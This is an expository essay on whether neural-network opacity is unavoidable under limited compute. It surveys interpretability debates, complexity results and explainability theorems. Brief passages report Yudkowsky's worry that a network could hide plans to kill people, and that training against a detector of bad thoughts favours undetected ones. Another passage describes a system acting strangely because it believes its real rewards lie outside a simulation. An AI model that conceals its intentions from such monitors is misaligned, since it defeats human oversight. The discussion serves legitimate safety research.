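# Is Opacity a Necessary Price of Capability Under Limited Compute?

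## What the question asks and who has answered it

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems in wide use today are neural networks, and the people who build them can seldom explain why a network gave one answer and not another. Researchers disagree about whether this was unavoidable. Some hold that a system with a limited budget for computation can be flexible and capable only if it relies on shortcuts that it learned from data and that people cannot read. Others think engineers could have built, or could still build, similarly capable systems whose workings people can follow. The question matters in practice because opacity makes faults hard to fix. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of networks, writes in *on optimism for interpretability* that when a model misbehaves, its developers get no error message that points to the fault, so they retrain it on different data and hope that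 this fixes the problem.

### Networks, parameters and compute

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and passes on the sum, usually after a small adjustment such as replacing a negative value with zero. The weights are the network's parameters. The units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and the weights between two layers form a matrix, or grid of numbers.

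*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023), explains how training sets these numbers, which nobody writes by hand. Training starts with large blocks of random numbers, with dimensions such as 4096 by 512 by 1024, or about 2.1 billion numbers in one block. Stochastic gradient descent then adjusts them in small steps, each of which would have slightly reduced the errors on recent examples. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters in all.

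Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to set the parameters, and running compute is the number used to produce each answer. GPT-3 uses nearly every parameter for each fragment of text it processes, with about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or roughly 350 billion operations per fragment. Training takes about three times as many per fragment, over hundreds of billions of fragments. Builders can trade one kind of compute against the other, for instance by training a small network for longer so that it takes less compute to run.

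Two terms from theoretical computer science recur in the debate. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. The measure ignores running time, so the shortest program may take extremely long to run. No general method can find that program. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. No known method is fast on every large case of an NP-hard problem, and none exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. NP-hardness describes worst cases, so many cases that come up in practice may still be easy.

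### What counts as opaque

Opacity here means the degree to which people cannot, with the resources they have, work out why a system gives its outputs. People confuse it with several related ideas.

Opacity differs from complexity, unpredictability and secrecy. A commercial game engine is too large for any one person to know, yet an engineer who sees a shadow in the wrong place can usually find the code that drew it. Even a rule simple enough for a child to follow can have results that are hard to predict. One such rule halves a whole number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, then repeats with the result. Every starting number up to 2<sup>71</sup> leads to 1, but the conjecture that all numbers do so (the Collatz conjecture) went unproved for more than eighty years. A lender can keep a ten-line scoring formula as a trade secret, while a laboratory can publish every weight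 of a network without readers understanding how it works.

It also matters who has to understand the model and how long they have. "Interpretable" covers several demands, which the computer scientist Zachary Lipton separates in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). He calls the strictest simulatability, which a model has if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation "in reasonable time". He points out that this could refer to the size of the whole model or to the length of a single calculation, and the two can differ widely. A decision tree 20 levels deep needs only 20 yes-or-no questions to reach an answer, but it can have more than a million endpoints. "Reasonable" is subjective, though human capacity is so limited that people can disagree about it by only a few orders of magnitude. Lipton concludes from this that no family of models is inherently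 readable, since an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Decomposability requires only that each input, parameter and step have an intuitive meaning, even if nobody can hold the whole model in mind. Even those meanings can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk in a simple linear model may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example a proof that it will settle on a unique solution. Simple linear models have this property, which modern networks lack. Explanations after the fact, in words, pictures or similar cases, may be useful without showing how the model works, and they are the only kind of interpretability that people offer.

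The same network can be opaque to a refused loan applicant, who has perhaps ten minutes and no training, and fairly clear to a laboratory's safety team, which may have months and other AI systems to help. Any claim about what transparency requires should therefore specify who needs to understand the network.

### The steps of the claim, and how strong it is

The claim that capability requires a loss of transparency has three steps, and evidence against one may not refute the others. In the first step, limited compute is supposed to force a system to use heuristics, which are shortcuts that usually give a good answer with little computation but don't guarantee a right one. A system without enough compute to examine every continuation of a chess game must judge positions by their visible features. An exact method that needed little compute across a wide range of tasks would undercut this step.

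The next step in the argument is the claim that flexible heuristics must be learned and numerous. People can write good heuristics by hand for one task. On this view, a system that must handle many tasks, including ones its builders did not plan for, needs too many heuristics to write by hand, so training has to fit them to data. A small set of general principles that handled the same tasks equally well would be a counterexample.

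The third step, from "learned" to "unreadable", does not follow from the other two. A program can learn a rule list from hospital records, and if the list is short, a doctor can read it. To conclude that capable systems must be opaque, one must also show that learned heuristics, in the quantity and form that flexible capability requires, take more effort to understand than people can give.

People also make these claims with very different degrees of strength. The strongest version, that a readable system of equal ability is impossible, is hard to defend in principle. Logically, an enormous staff of programmers could write a chatbot in tidy Python, with a chess engine in one file, an algebra package in another, a rhyme checker for poems, and a long list of facts that includes "penguins live in Antarctica". If someone changed that entry to Canada, penguins would turn up in the chatbot's poems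 about Canada. But writing such a program would take a very long time.

A more moderate version is that readable systems are possible but are less accurate or need more compute or human labour. People disagree about how large these differences are. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, for one, holds that they are close to zero for many high-stakes decisions based on tables of data. The weakest version is only that nobody has yet found out how to read the networks we have. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a view of this kind in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. If so, the opacity of today's systems reflects the state of research, although extracting the explanations could still take a lot of compute or labour.

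### The complaint about inscrutable matrices

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, gave the debate its catchphrase, "giant inscrutable matrices". In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) complains that nobody has any idea what is going on inside them, and that graphs of where a network directs its attention don't show whether it was planning to kill people. He doesn't think reading the matrices would be enough, because discovering that a middling system has such plans doesn't tell anyone how to build a stronger one without them. Training a system against a detector of bad thoughts also partly rewards bad thoughts that the detector misses. And he expects the contents to be too alien to translate well into human concepts.

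The same essay holds that a relatively simple core structure explains why complicated cognitive machines work at all. Many readers have concluded from the two ideas that the field made a wrong turn and that a cleaner design was available. But Cole Wyeth argues in *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025) that a simple core need not make a readable system, because a short procedure can produce a very complicated result. He expects a short algorithm for intelligence to end up looking like noise after enough learning.

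In August 2025 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, turned the objection into a dilemma. If people write facts such as "tires are usually black" into the source code, they must also cover the tires that are not black, the black ones that have got muddy, and every similar exception, until the code is too long for anyone to follow. He gives Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand, as a cautionary example. If people leave such facts out, the code must define an algorithm that learns them. That algorithm may well be short and clear, but so was GPT-3's, and Yudkowsky counts GPT-3 among the inscrutable systems.

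Byrnes considered what else the complaint might mean. Using fewer parameters would not help much, because an adult knows about 20,000 words, so a model with 175,000 parameters would have fewer than nine per word, even if it used none for other knowledge, such as facts about tires. Another notation would not help much either, because a causal diagram with 175 billion arrows would consist of statements such as "node 484280985 connects to node 687664334 with weight 0.034".

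One reply to his dilemma came from computer security, where engineers make complex products secure by restricting how they are built. Proving things about a program is often easy if it was written for that purpose in a suitable formal language, and very hard if it was downloaded as an unlabelled string of machine code. Byrnes largely agreed and offered cleaner examples. Anyone can write a program that is certain to stop, for instance, but for some unfamiliar programs it is impossible in practice even to guess whether they will. On this view, the mistake was to let training produce any arrangement of numbers that works. A learning algorithm might instead have stored what it learned as concepts in a known format, even if there were a billion of them. The dilemma does leave this possibility open, because it shows that knowledge of the world has to be learned and bulky, but not what form it has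 to take. However, someone still has to find a restricted way of building that reaches the ability of a language model.

Other respondents would settle for understanding only part of a system. They said its knowledge of the world may be a mess, so long as people can read its goals and its way of making decisions, which could be far smaller. Early researchers on the mathematics of rational agents seem to have hoped for roughly this. They assumed that knowledge and decision-making can be separated, but language models have no obvious separation between them, since training mixes both into a single network. Readable goals might not be sufficient anyway, because a system with harmless-looking goals can still act strangely if it believes that everything around it is a simulation and that its real rewards lie outside. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* instead proposes reading the system's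 model of the world. It argues that people can realistically hope to read this part in full, because such models will tend to form a separate module of consistently formatted pieces that stand for recognisable concepts.

### Labels, and what they track

Byrnes's remark about the causal diagram repeats a point that the alignment researcher John Wentworth had made at more length in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). Wentworth starts from a textbook diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The labels make the diagram easy to understand, but the mathematics doesn't use them. The same code could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect a person's sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. Replacing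 the labels with random strings would leave the model's content unchanged but remove most of its clarity.

Wentworth sees interpretability as the task of connecting the quantities inside a model to things outside it. A researcher who finds a unit in a network that responds to trees has to check that it responds to trees in general and to nothing else. A node labelled "tree" needs the same check, and the label only makes the check easier to forget. He suggests that people are lucky that neural networks are winning, because at least their ignorance is obvious. The same reasoning applies to large hand-written programs, where a variable can come to represent something other than what its name suggests, as happens in many ordinary bugs.

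Critics replied that the title claims too much. In a review attached to the essay, the reviewer grants that a probabilistic model with 5 unlabelled parameters is plainly easier to read than a neural network that needs 5,000 to solve the same problem. But if the figures are a trillion and a quadrillion, the reviewer argues, neither is readable and the comparison hardly matters. Other critics said the essay conflates what a symbol stands for with how the parts combine to produce the output. A person can trace how a decision tree reaches each decision even if its labels are doubtful. If researchers found that a neural network was running a known procedure for weighing evidence over a huge, tangled set of variables, they would count it as great progress, and anyone who builds a probabilistic model knows that much about it from the start.

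These objections limit the conclusion but don't overturn it. Small models with hand-picked variables are easier to read because they are small and because people chose the variables. To match a neural network on a broad task, a logical or probabilistic model would have to learn its own structure, and its nodes would then lack trustworthy names. Changing the formalism therefore helps somewhat, chiefly with how the parts combine, but it does not by itself refute the inference that a learned model will be unreadable.

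### The world or the matrices

If a change of notation does so little, the difficulty may lie in what the models are about. This is the main contention of 1a3orn, who argues that no other kind of model would be simpler if it were trained on all human text until it predicted the next word as well as GPT-4 does. Text can discuss anything that exists, might exist or could not exist, so a model that predicts it well has to encode an understanding of the entire world, and that will be hard to read in any form.

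Two arguments support this. First, general intelligence seems to need masses of connected units. Clever animals seem to have become clever by adding more of the same simple units, and fairly plain networks outperformed decades of specialised programs for speech, translation and vision. Second, matrices are the most convenient of such systems to study, because they work in step and a researcher can copy every number in them. Brain cells fire at their own times, and in a physical device that imitated them, even reading the strength of a connection might take a great deal of work.

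1a3orn admits that the historical record is not proof. Evolution can reach only what small, blind changes can produce, which is why animals have legs and not wheels, but human designers don't have that restriction. The claim about text rests on a rhetorical question, and no experiment supports it. Taken literally, the claim is probably false, because among all possible models there is very likely a simpler one that predicts just as well, though people might not be able to find it.

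Researchers who study networks objected that the matrices add difficulties of their own. Networks pack overlapping concepts into the same units, and every unit in a layer can influence every unit in the next, so it is difficult to show that one thing does not affect another. 1a3orn accepted that the essay had made the work sound too easy. That concession matters because a different design might remove the difficulty that comes from this packing, whatever the world is like.

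A sharper exchange concerned what success at reading networks would imply. The critic argued that if researchers can translate a network into a readable description, then such a description exists, and it makes sense to wish that people had written it directly. The reply was that a description can exist without being findable. One can convert any network of a common type into an exactly equivalent decision tree, though perhaps an astronomically large one, but it does not follow that a method that searches among decision trees would have found that tree in any feasible time. The critic responded that training searches blindly, and that a designer who understood the subject should need fewer steps. Neither side could settle the dispute by argument, because it depends on how much such understanding helps and how long it takes to acquire.

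### Learning a model that people can read

Thane Ruthenis, an independent alignment researcher, wants to avoid the choice between writing knowledge by hand and learning it in an unreadable form. His *Research Agenda* (September 2025) proposes an automatic process that turns data into a model of the world written in a symbolic language. Understanding the model would still be hard, like learning a vast codebase and a new physics textbook at once. It would take one person far longer than Lipton's "reasonable time", though a well-funded team might manage it.

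Ruthenis cites the human mind as proof that this can be done. People have small working memories but still understand economies and organisms, by breaking them into parts, understanding each part, and then thinking about the whole in terms of the parts. He infers that the world itself has a structure that can be understood in steps, each simple given the ones before. A process that compressed enough varied data as far as possible would have to use that structure, since a good summary at one level saves repeating the details below it.

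Compression alone could still produce gibberish, so he would measure the model's length in a language that people already read, such as Python. A neural network hidden in the model would then make it much longer, because each parameter would add to the length, while a chain of short definitions would add little. If the process needed concepts that people lack, it would have to define them as briefly as possible using concepts people have, and a reader could follow those definitions.

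The weak point in Ruthenis's proposal is the search for a symbolic model. He accepts that earlier attempts to learn such models failed because the space of possible models is so hard to move through, and that each aid to movement makes the method more like a neural network. He answers that only the output has to be symbolic, so any method can be used to find it. He also argues that readability should add only a fixed overhead, because any general-purpose programming language can interpret any other. But that argument limits only the length of the program. It doesn't limit how long it takes to find a short one, which is what matters when compute is limited.

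A commenter who works on program induction, the automatic discovery of programs from examples, judged that Ruthenis's plan would need a revolution in that field or even a complete solution to its central problem. Ruthenis replied that before the car, travel at 120 kilometres an hour would have looked like a problem in horse-breeding, and that he means to use other tools. The commenter was not persuaded, said the field has used neural methods and layered representations for years, and asked what was new in the plan. Ruthenis said he would answer in private. He describes one of his three subproblems as well developed in theory, another as not yet formal, and the last, how to divide raw data into usable sets, as almost untouched.

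Others doubted that a model of the world can be learned without an agent that has goals. They argued that a learner needs a purpose to know when to stop, since it could study even wrinkled shirts forever, down to whether the sheep's diet affects the wrinkles in wool. Ruthenis proposes that people supply the purpose through the data they choose and the questions they ask.

Ruthenis's existence proof, the human mind, is also less secure than it looks. Yudkowsky holds that words trace only a partly readable outer layer of human thought, and Lipton allows that people may decide by one process and explain by another. Ruthenis concedes in a footnote that only intuition may have access to some parts of a person's model of the world, but replies that an external model as understandable as our own would be good enough. That might be true for many purposes, but if most human thought happens without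 words, the mind is evidence only that an unreadable system can have a readable summary, which is a weaker result than his proposal needs.

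## Why a reasoner with limited compute needs shortcuts

The best mathematical support for the idea that limited compute forces a system to use shortcuts comes from work on Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a causal diagram, such as the one with the sprinkler and the wet pavement, plus a table for each variable that lists its probabilities for every combination of values of its direct causes. Inference means working out how likely one thing is given others, such as how likely it is that it rained if the pavement is slippery. Planning usually requires inference too, because comparing two actions requires estimating how likely each is to succeed.

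The obvious method adds up the probabilities of all the situations that fit the evidence. This is easy with five variables, but 40 unknown yes-or-no variables give about 1.1 trillion situations, and each further variable doubles the number. Better methods avoid much of this work, but Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard, so no method is fast on every network unless P = NP.

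*Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that the proof works by encoding a logic problem, Boolean satisfiability (SAT), as a network. The problem is to determine whether any choice of true and false for a formula's variables makes the whole formula true. In the network, a coin toss sets each variable, each clause has a node that is true when the clause holds, and final nodes are true only when all the clauses hold. For example, in the formula "(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c)", each clause rules out one of the eight combinations of values. Six remain, so the last node is true with probability 0.75. If a formula has no solution, that probability is exactly zero. Anyone who could always tell quickly whether it was above zero could therefore solve every SAT problem quickly, and SAT is NP-hard.

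Accepting approximate probabilities instead of exact ones does not help in general. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that it is also NP-hard to guarantee an answer within a fixed margin of the truth, say 0.1, or within a fixed factor of it. (The margin has to be below one half, since the answer 0.5 is never off by more than that.) Random sampling does not solve the problem in general either. A sampler simulates the network many times, keeps the runs that match the evidence and counts how often the event occurs in them. If the evidence fits only one of 2<sup>100</sup> equally likely combinations, practically no run will match.

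A reasoner that must answer every question on time has reason to use heuristics, because it won't always have enough compute to find the exact answer, or even an approximate one that it can vouch for.

### Networks on which inference is cheap

However, Cooper's result concerns the worst networks, and many useful ones are much easier. In a chain of 1,000 yes-or-no variables, each depending only on the one before, a program can work along the chain with a few thousand multiplications, although there are 2<sup>1000</sup> possible situations. The difficulty depends on treewidth, which is roughly the number of variables a program has to consider together as it works through the network. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag explain in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010) that the time for exact inference grows exponentially with the treewidth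 but only in proportion to the size of the network. Engineers have a rule of thumb for this, which is to give each variable few direct causes. Networks built that way give exact answers with little compute, and they are fairly readable if people chose the variables.

Dagum and Luby later found another easy case. Their proof that approximation is hard applies to networks that may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, as they note in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (1997). They gave a fast randomised method for networks without such extremes. The relevant measure is the ratio by which a variable's causes can change its probability. If fever has a probability of 0.6 with flu and 0.1 without, the ratio is 6, which is harmless. A strict logical rule makes something certain in one case and impossible in another, so the ratio has no limit. Encoding a SAT puzzle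 in a network requires such rules. Huggins concludes that determinism is the problem and that a designer might do better to restrict the probabilities than the shape of the network.

The hardness results therefore show that a system can't have exact answers, speed and complete generality together. They don't prove that every capable system needs heuristics, because a designer may be able to give up generality with little loss. The results don't favour opaque systems either. Complexity theorists expect that neither a neural network of practical size nor a readable program can solve all the hard cases. If the network does better in practice, this must be because training has fitted it to the cases that come up.

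### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Kwisthout and his co-authors also argued that no method that accepts arbitrary networks can be fast on those with large treewidth. Their proof assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026.

The exponential time hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the form of SAT in which each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". Trying every assignment of n variables takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps. Exact methods can do better without any learning. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes one from 1985 whose running time grows like 1.618<sup>n</sup>. For 100 variables it needs about 1.6 billion times fewer steps than trying every assignment, but at 10<sup>8</sup> steps a second it would still take about 250,000 years. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and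 Mohan Paturi proposed that such improvements have a limit, and that there is some constant c above zero such that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps.

According to Lance Fortnow in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's method takes 2 to the power of a constant times n × (log log n / √log n), apart from minor factors. The part in brackets shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the running time eventually falls below 2<sup>cn</sup> for every positive c. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation. An internal Claude model found the core of the proof without human input, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

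The new method saves nothing in practice because the factor in brackets shrinks extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is about 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.31 for 2<sup>1024</sup> variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used OpenAI's own settings to calculate when the method stops being a plain exhaustive search. Even the faster version does so only when the variables and clauses number at least 2<sup>131071</sup>, so the method tries every assignment on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

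The refutation removes the support for many other claims. Theorists had used the hypothesis, or a stronger version that is now also refuted, to argue that finding the largest group of mutual friends among n people takes exponential time, and that no method can compare two long strings of text much faster than in time proportional to the square of their length. The argument that fast inference requires small treewidth loses its support too. Fortnow points out that these conclusions may still be true but now need other proofs.

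P versus NP remains open, and the results of Cooper and of Dagum and Luby never depended on the stronger hypothesis. The new method also doesn't speed up most other NP-hard problems. The best methods for the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through n cities, still take roughly 2<sup>n</sup> steps, because translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch notes that the refuted hypothesis always had weaker support than P ≠ NP. A fast method for SAT would also solve every other problem in NP, which he finds hard to believe, but no comparable theorem supported the claim about exponential time. He suggests replacing it with the weaker hypothesis that, for some c between 0 and 1, no method solves 3-SAT in about 2 to the power n<sup>c</sup> steps. If c were one half, a formula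 with 10,000 variables could still take 2<sup>100</sup> steps.

People who argue that limited compute forces shortcuts should therefore stop saying that 3-SAT is known, or even likely, to need exponential time, though they can still say that nobody has a method that is fast on every case. Little has changed in practice. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that the new method will never beat conflict-driven clause learning, the standard technique in practical SAT solvers. These solvers guess values for variables and, at each dead end, record a new clause that keeps them from repeating the mistake. They often handle formulas with a million variables. Fortnow also writes that, apart from breaking codes, he is running out of real problems for which people would still need P = NP. This suggests that good shortcuts exist for most of the hard problems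 people care about.

### Paying in training to save running time

A learned shortcut can greatly reduce the search needed to choose a move in a game. Suppose every position has 30 legal moves and a computer can examine 10<sup>8</sup> positions a second. To look 8 moves ahead, counting both players' moves, it must examine 30<sup>8</sup>, or about 6.6 × 10<sup>11</sup>, positions, which takes 1.8 hours. Suppose the computer has also learned an evaluation function, a formula that estimates from the features of a position who is likely to win. If the estimates are good enough for the search to stop after 4 moves, the computer examines only 810,000 positions, which takes 0.008 seconds.

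The evaluation takes time, but even if it made each position 1,000 times slower to examine, a move would take only about 8 seconds. It also needs memory and training. If training took 1,000 hours on the same machine, the time saved would make up for it after about 550 moves. In effect, the builder uses memory and a single round of training compute to reduce the compute needed for every move. The extreme case is a table with the best reply to every position, which would need hardly any running time. But chess, for example, has more than 10<sup>40</sup> legal positions, far too many to store.

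The chess example is better evidence that a computer needs shortcuts than that it needs learned ones. A person could write an evaluation function by hand, for instance by giving each type of piece a value and adding up the values. To find out whether learned evaluations are better, we would have to look at the history of chess engines.

Some shortcuts risk only speed, not correctness. Once the computer finds one reply that makes a move bad, it can skip the other replies to that move. This technique, called alpha-beta pruning, can return the same answer as a full search 8 moves deep after examining as few as 1.6 million positions, which takes 0.016 seconds. To get near that figure, the computer has to try the best moves first, so it needs a rough idea of which moves are good. If that idea is wrong, the search takes longer but returns the same answer. Similarly, a SAT solver's guesses affect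 how long it takes but not whether a solution it finds is correct. A system with limited compute can therefore sometimes keep guaranteed correctness by giving up guaranteed speed, but not when it must answer by a deadline.

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian gave this kind of trade a general definition in 1995. No real machine can work out the best action in every situation, as older theories expected a rational agent to do, so they looked for the best program for a given machine. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that fits on the machine would get better average results in the environments it will face, counting the harm done by slow decisions. The best program might be a large store of ready-made responses on a machine with a slow processor and plenty of memory, and a search on a fast machine with little memory.

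They also offered a looser standard, because the single best program is usually too hard to identify. A program meets this standard if, on sufficiently difficult cases, it would match any rival if it had a machine faster by some fixed factor.

Bounded optimality explains why a sensible designer would use shortcuts, but it doesn't determine whether people can read them. The best program for a machine might be short and tidy. The definition also leaves out the work the designer must do to find that program. A designer with limited compute may have to accept whatever program training finds, even if a more readable one would run just as well.

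### Legg's theorem on powerful predictors

None of this shows that flexible shortcuts have to be numerous. The closest thing to a proof is in Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), which studies programs that predict sequences of zeros and ones. A predictor reads the bits so far and guesses the next one. It learns a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, measured in bits.

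Legg proved that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity greater than n − c. The constant c depends on the programming language but not on n or the predictor.

To prove this, we can take any predictor and construct an infinite sequence that it never learns. Each bit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing all the earlier bits, so the predictor is wrong about every bit. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 gets the sequence 1111…, and one that guesses 0 at first and then repeats the last bit it saw gets 1010….

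A program can produce this sequence by running the predictor and flipping each guess, so the sequence can't be much more complex than the predictor. If the shortest version of the predictor has K bits and the extra instructions take c bits, the sequence has a complexity of at most K + c. The predictor doesn't learn this sequence, so if it learns every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must have a complexity above n. Then K + c is greater than n, so K is greater than n − c. The proof also covers predictors that guess randomly, because the sequence can always continue with whichever bit the predictor is less likely to guess.

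Legg adds that an agent that learns from rewards has to predict them, so the theorem applies to such agents too. The theorem rules out a short program that learns everything up to a high level of complexity. It has less to do with limited compute than its resemblance to the second step of the claim suggests.

Legg allows his predictors unlimited time, memory and data, so his theorem also covers limited predictors. But the length it requires of a predictor depends on the range of sequences to be learned, and would be the same on an infinitely fast computer. He notes that a version of the theorem holds for complexity measures that include running time, but a program can score high on such a measure by being slow instead of long.

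Given unlimited compute, a short program can learn any sequence that people are likely to meet. Legg describes one fixed predictor that learns every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2<sup>n</sup> steps to produce. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2<sup>n+1</sup> steps each, and copies the next bit from the first program that agrees with the data. Only sequences that repeatedly break this time limit can require a long predictor, and the limit exceeds 10<sup>30</sup> steps at the hundredth bit. So the sequences that require complex predictors are impossible to compute in practice, and the ones in the proof were constructed only to defeat a particular predictor.

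The short predictor is too slow to be practical. A system without enough compute to run every program needs some prior idea of which ones are worth running, and storing that knowledge takes space. This argument for long programs is plausible and fits the game example, but Legg didn't prove it.

He also showed that some short predictors can learn sequences far more complex than themselves, which weakens the case that shortcuts must be numerous. For example, the rule "find the block that keeps repeating and continue it" learns every repeating sequence, even if the block is a million random digits. A predictor has to be long only if it must learn every sequence up to some level of complexity, and few real tasks require that.

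### A short procedure and a long number

Legg also showed how to build a predictor that is barely longer than the theorem requires. Among all programs of up to n bits, some write endless sequences, while others stop or get stuck. The predictor stores h, the number that write endless sequences. To guess the next bit, it runs all the programs side by side until h of them have written enough bits to include it, then follows one whose output matches the data so far. Eventually only the programs that write endless sequences have written enough bits, so the predictor settles on a correct one.

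The procedure takes one paragraph to explain. Nearly all of the predictor's length is in h, which for n = 1,000 has up to about 300 decimal digits. A person can understand what the program does and what h means, but nobody could explain why h has that value, because no general method can determine which programs go on writing forever. Still, the predictor lacks the tangled structure that makes a neural network hard to read, so a program can be as complex as Legg's theorem requires and have a design that is easy to understand.

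By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Legg builds on this to show that, for large enough n, no such system can prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n. If one could, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one about such a predictor, then print that predictor. The program would need only some fixed code and the number n, which takes about log<sub>2</sub> n bits. The predictor would therefore have a description much shorter than n bits, which Legg's first theorem rules out. Legg estimates that the limit on provable cases is around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language.

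Legg infers that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. This gives some support to the idea that powerful shortcuts must be learned, since no designer could derive the best ones from first principles. But the limit applies only to proofs of a sweeping guarantee. Legg proved that the predictor described above works for some value of h, but for large n mathematicians can't prove which value is the right one. An engineer who wants to understand why a model refused a loan doesn't need a proof about all sequences.

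### Whether short learners turn into noise

Cole Wyeth combined several of these ideas in May 2025 in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, which he labels "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification". He expects a short learner to end up looking like noise because he thinks methods generally become more complicated as they approach the limits of what is possible. He supports this view with the experience of deep learning and three mathematical ideas, but admits that his more rigorous reasons apply less widely.

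The first of these ideas is Legg's theorem. Wyeth observes that the code that trains a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, is fairly simple. But people care about the finished model, which can pick up new patterns from the text in front of it. The theorem applies to that model as a predictor, so a model that can learn a wide range of patterns can't be simple. This is a fair use of the theorem, though no language model learns every sequence up to a high complexity. Anyone who has the training code, the training data and the random starting numbers can reproduce the weights, so the weights can't be much more complex than those three combined. The code is short, and a short program can generate the starting numbers, so nearly all the complexity must come from the data. This fits Byrnes and 1a3orn's view that models are complicated because the world is complicated.

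Wyeth's second idea is that a perfectly compressed object looks like noise, because any remaining pattern would allow further compression. He reasons that if understanding is a kind of compression, a mind full of deep understanding would look like white noise from outside. But a compressed text file also looks like gibberish until a program unpacks it, so whether something looks like noise depends on the reader's tools and time.

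*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes this dependence precise. It divides the information in data into the structure that an observer with a given amount of compute can detect, which it calls epiplexity, and the remainder, which looks random to that observer. A list of coin tosses is very random and has almost no structure, since no model describes it better than a one-line model does. The output of a good encryption program can look just as random to an observer with little compute, although a short program produced it. So two things that look equally noisy can differ greatly in how much there is to understand. Wyeth's worry remains, because people also have limited compute, and extracting a network's structure might take more than they have.

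A deeper problem with the argument about compression is that the shortest program for a task is often slow. A reasoner short of running time should therefore store many results in a longer, ready-to-use form rather than compress its knowledge as far as possible. Present networks are not close to maximal compression either, since engineers often store their weights in a quarter of the original space with little loss of ability.

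Wyeth's last mathematical support is Manuel Blum's 1967 speedup theorem. Blum proved that some computable functions have no fastest program, because for every program that computes such a function, another is much faster on all but finitely many inputs. Wyeth takes this as proof that methods can go on improving forever without reaching a best one. A commenter on his essay explained how the faster programs work. Computing such a function involves simulating a list of machines, with vastly more steps for those near the beginning. A faster program stores the results for the first few machines in a table instead of simulating them, and a still faster program has a longer table. Some entries record that a machine never stops, which may be true but impossible to prove from the usual axioms of mathematics.

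Blum's theorem is in one way better evidence for the claim than Legg's, because it does involve a trade between running time and stored knowledge, like the one in the game example. However, Blum constructed his functions to have this property, and many ordinary tasks have a best method. To find the largest number in an unsorted list, for instance, a program must look at every number once, and a simple loop does that. The stored knowledge that grows in Blum's case is also a plain table. A person can easily read the entry "machine 17 never stops", though they may never learn why it is true.

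Size alone therefore doesn't make a system opaque. The English Wikipedia contains billions of words, and no short program could reproduce it, yet a reader who wants to know about penguins can find the article and understand it in a few minutes. This works because the articles are in a familiar language, the titles are reliable, and most articles make sense on their own. A system with billions of learned shortcuts could be similarly readable if people could find the few that mattered for a given answer. It would be much harder to read if every answer depended on thousands at once.

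## What can be proved about the cost of an explanation

Limited compute may force a system to store many learned shortcuts, but this makes the system opaque only if explaining them takes more resources than people have. Theorists have tried to prove how difficult explanation must be. Their results are hard to compare because they measure different things, such as the length of an explanation, the computing time needed to answer a question about a model, or the quality lost by requiring a readable form.

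### Explanations shorter than the model

The most general result concerns length. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats a model as a function from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a second function that approximates the first and is simple enough for people to understand. A function is simple if it has low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a short program can compute it. Rao's complexity gap theorem states that if an explanation's complexity is lower than the model's by more than a small constant, the explanation's output differs from the model's for at least one input.

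The proof is short. If the simpler function agreed with the model on every input, the two would be the same function. The explanation's short program would then also compute the model, so the model would be equally simple. The theorem adds little to the definition of Kolmogorov complexity, and it applies to a spreadsheet as much as to a neural network.

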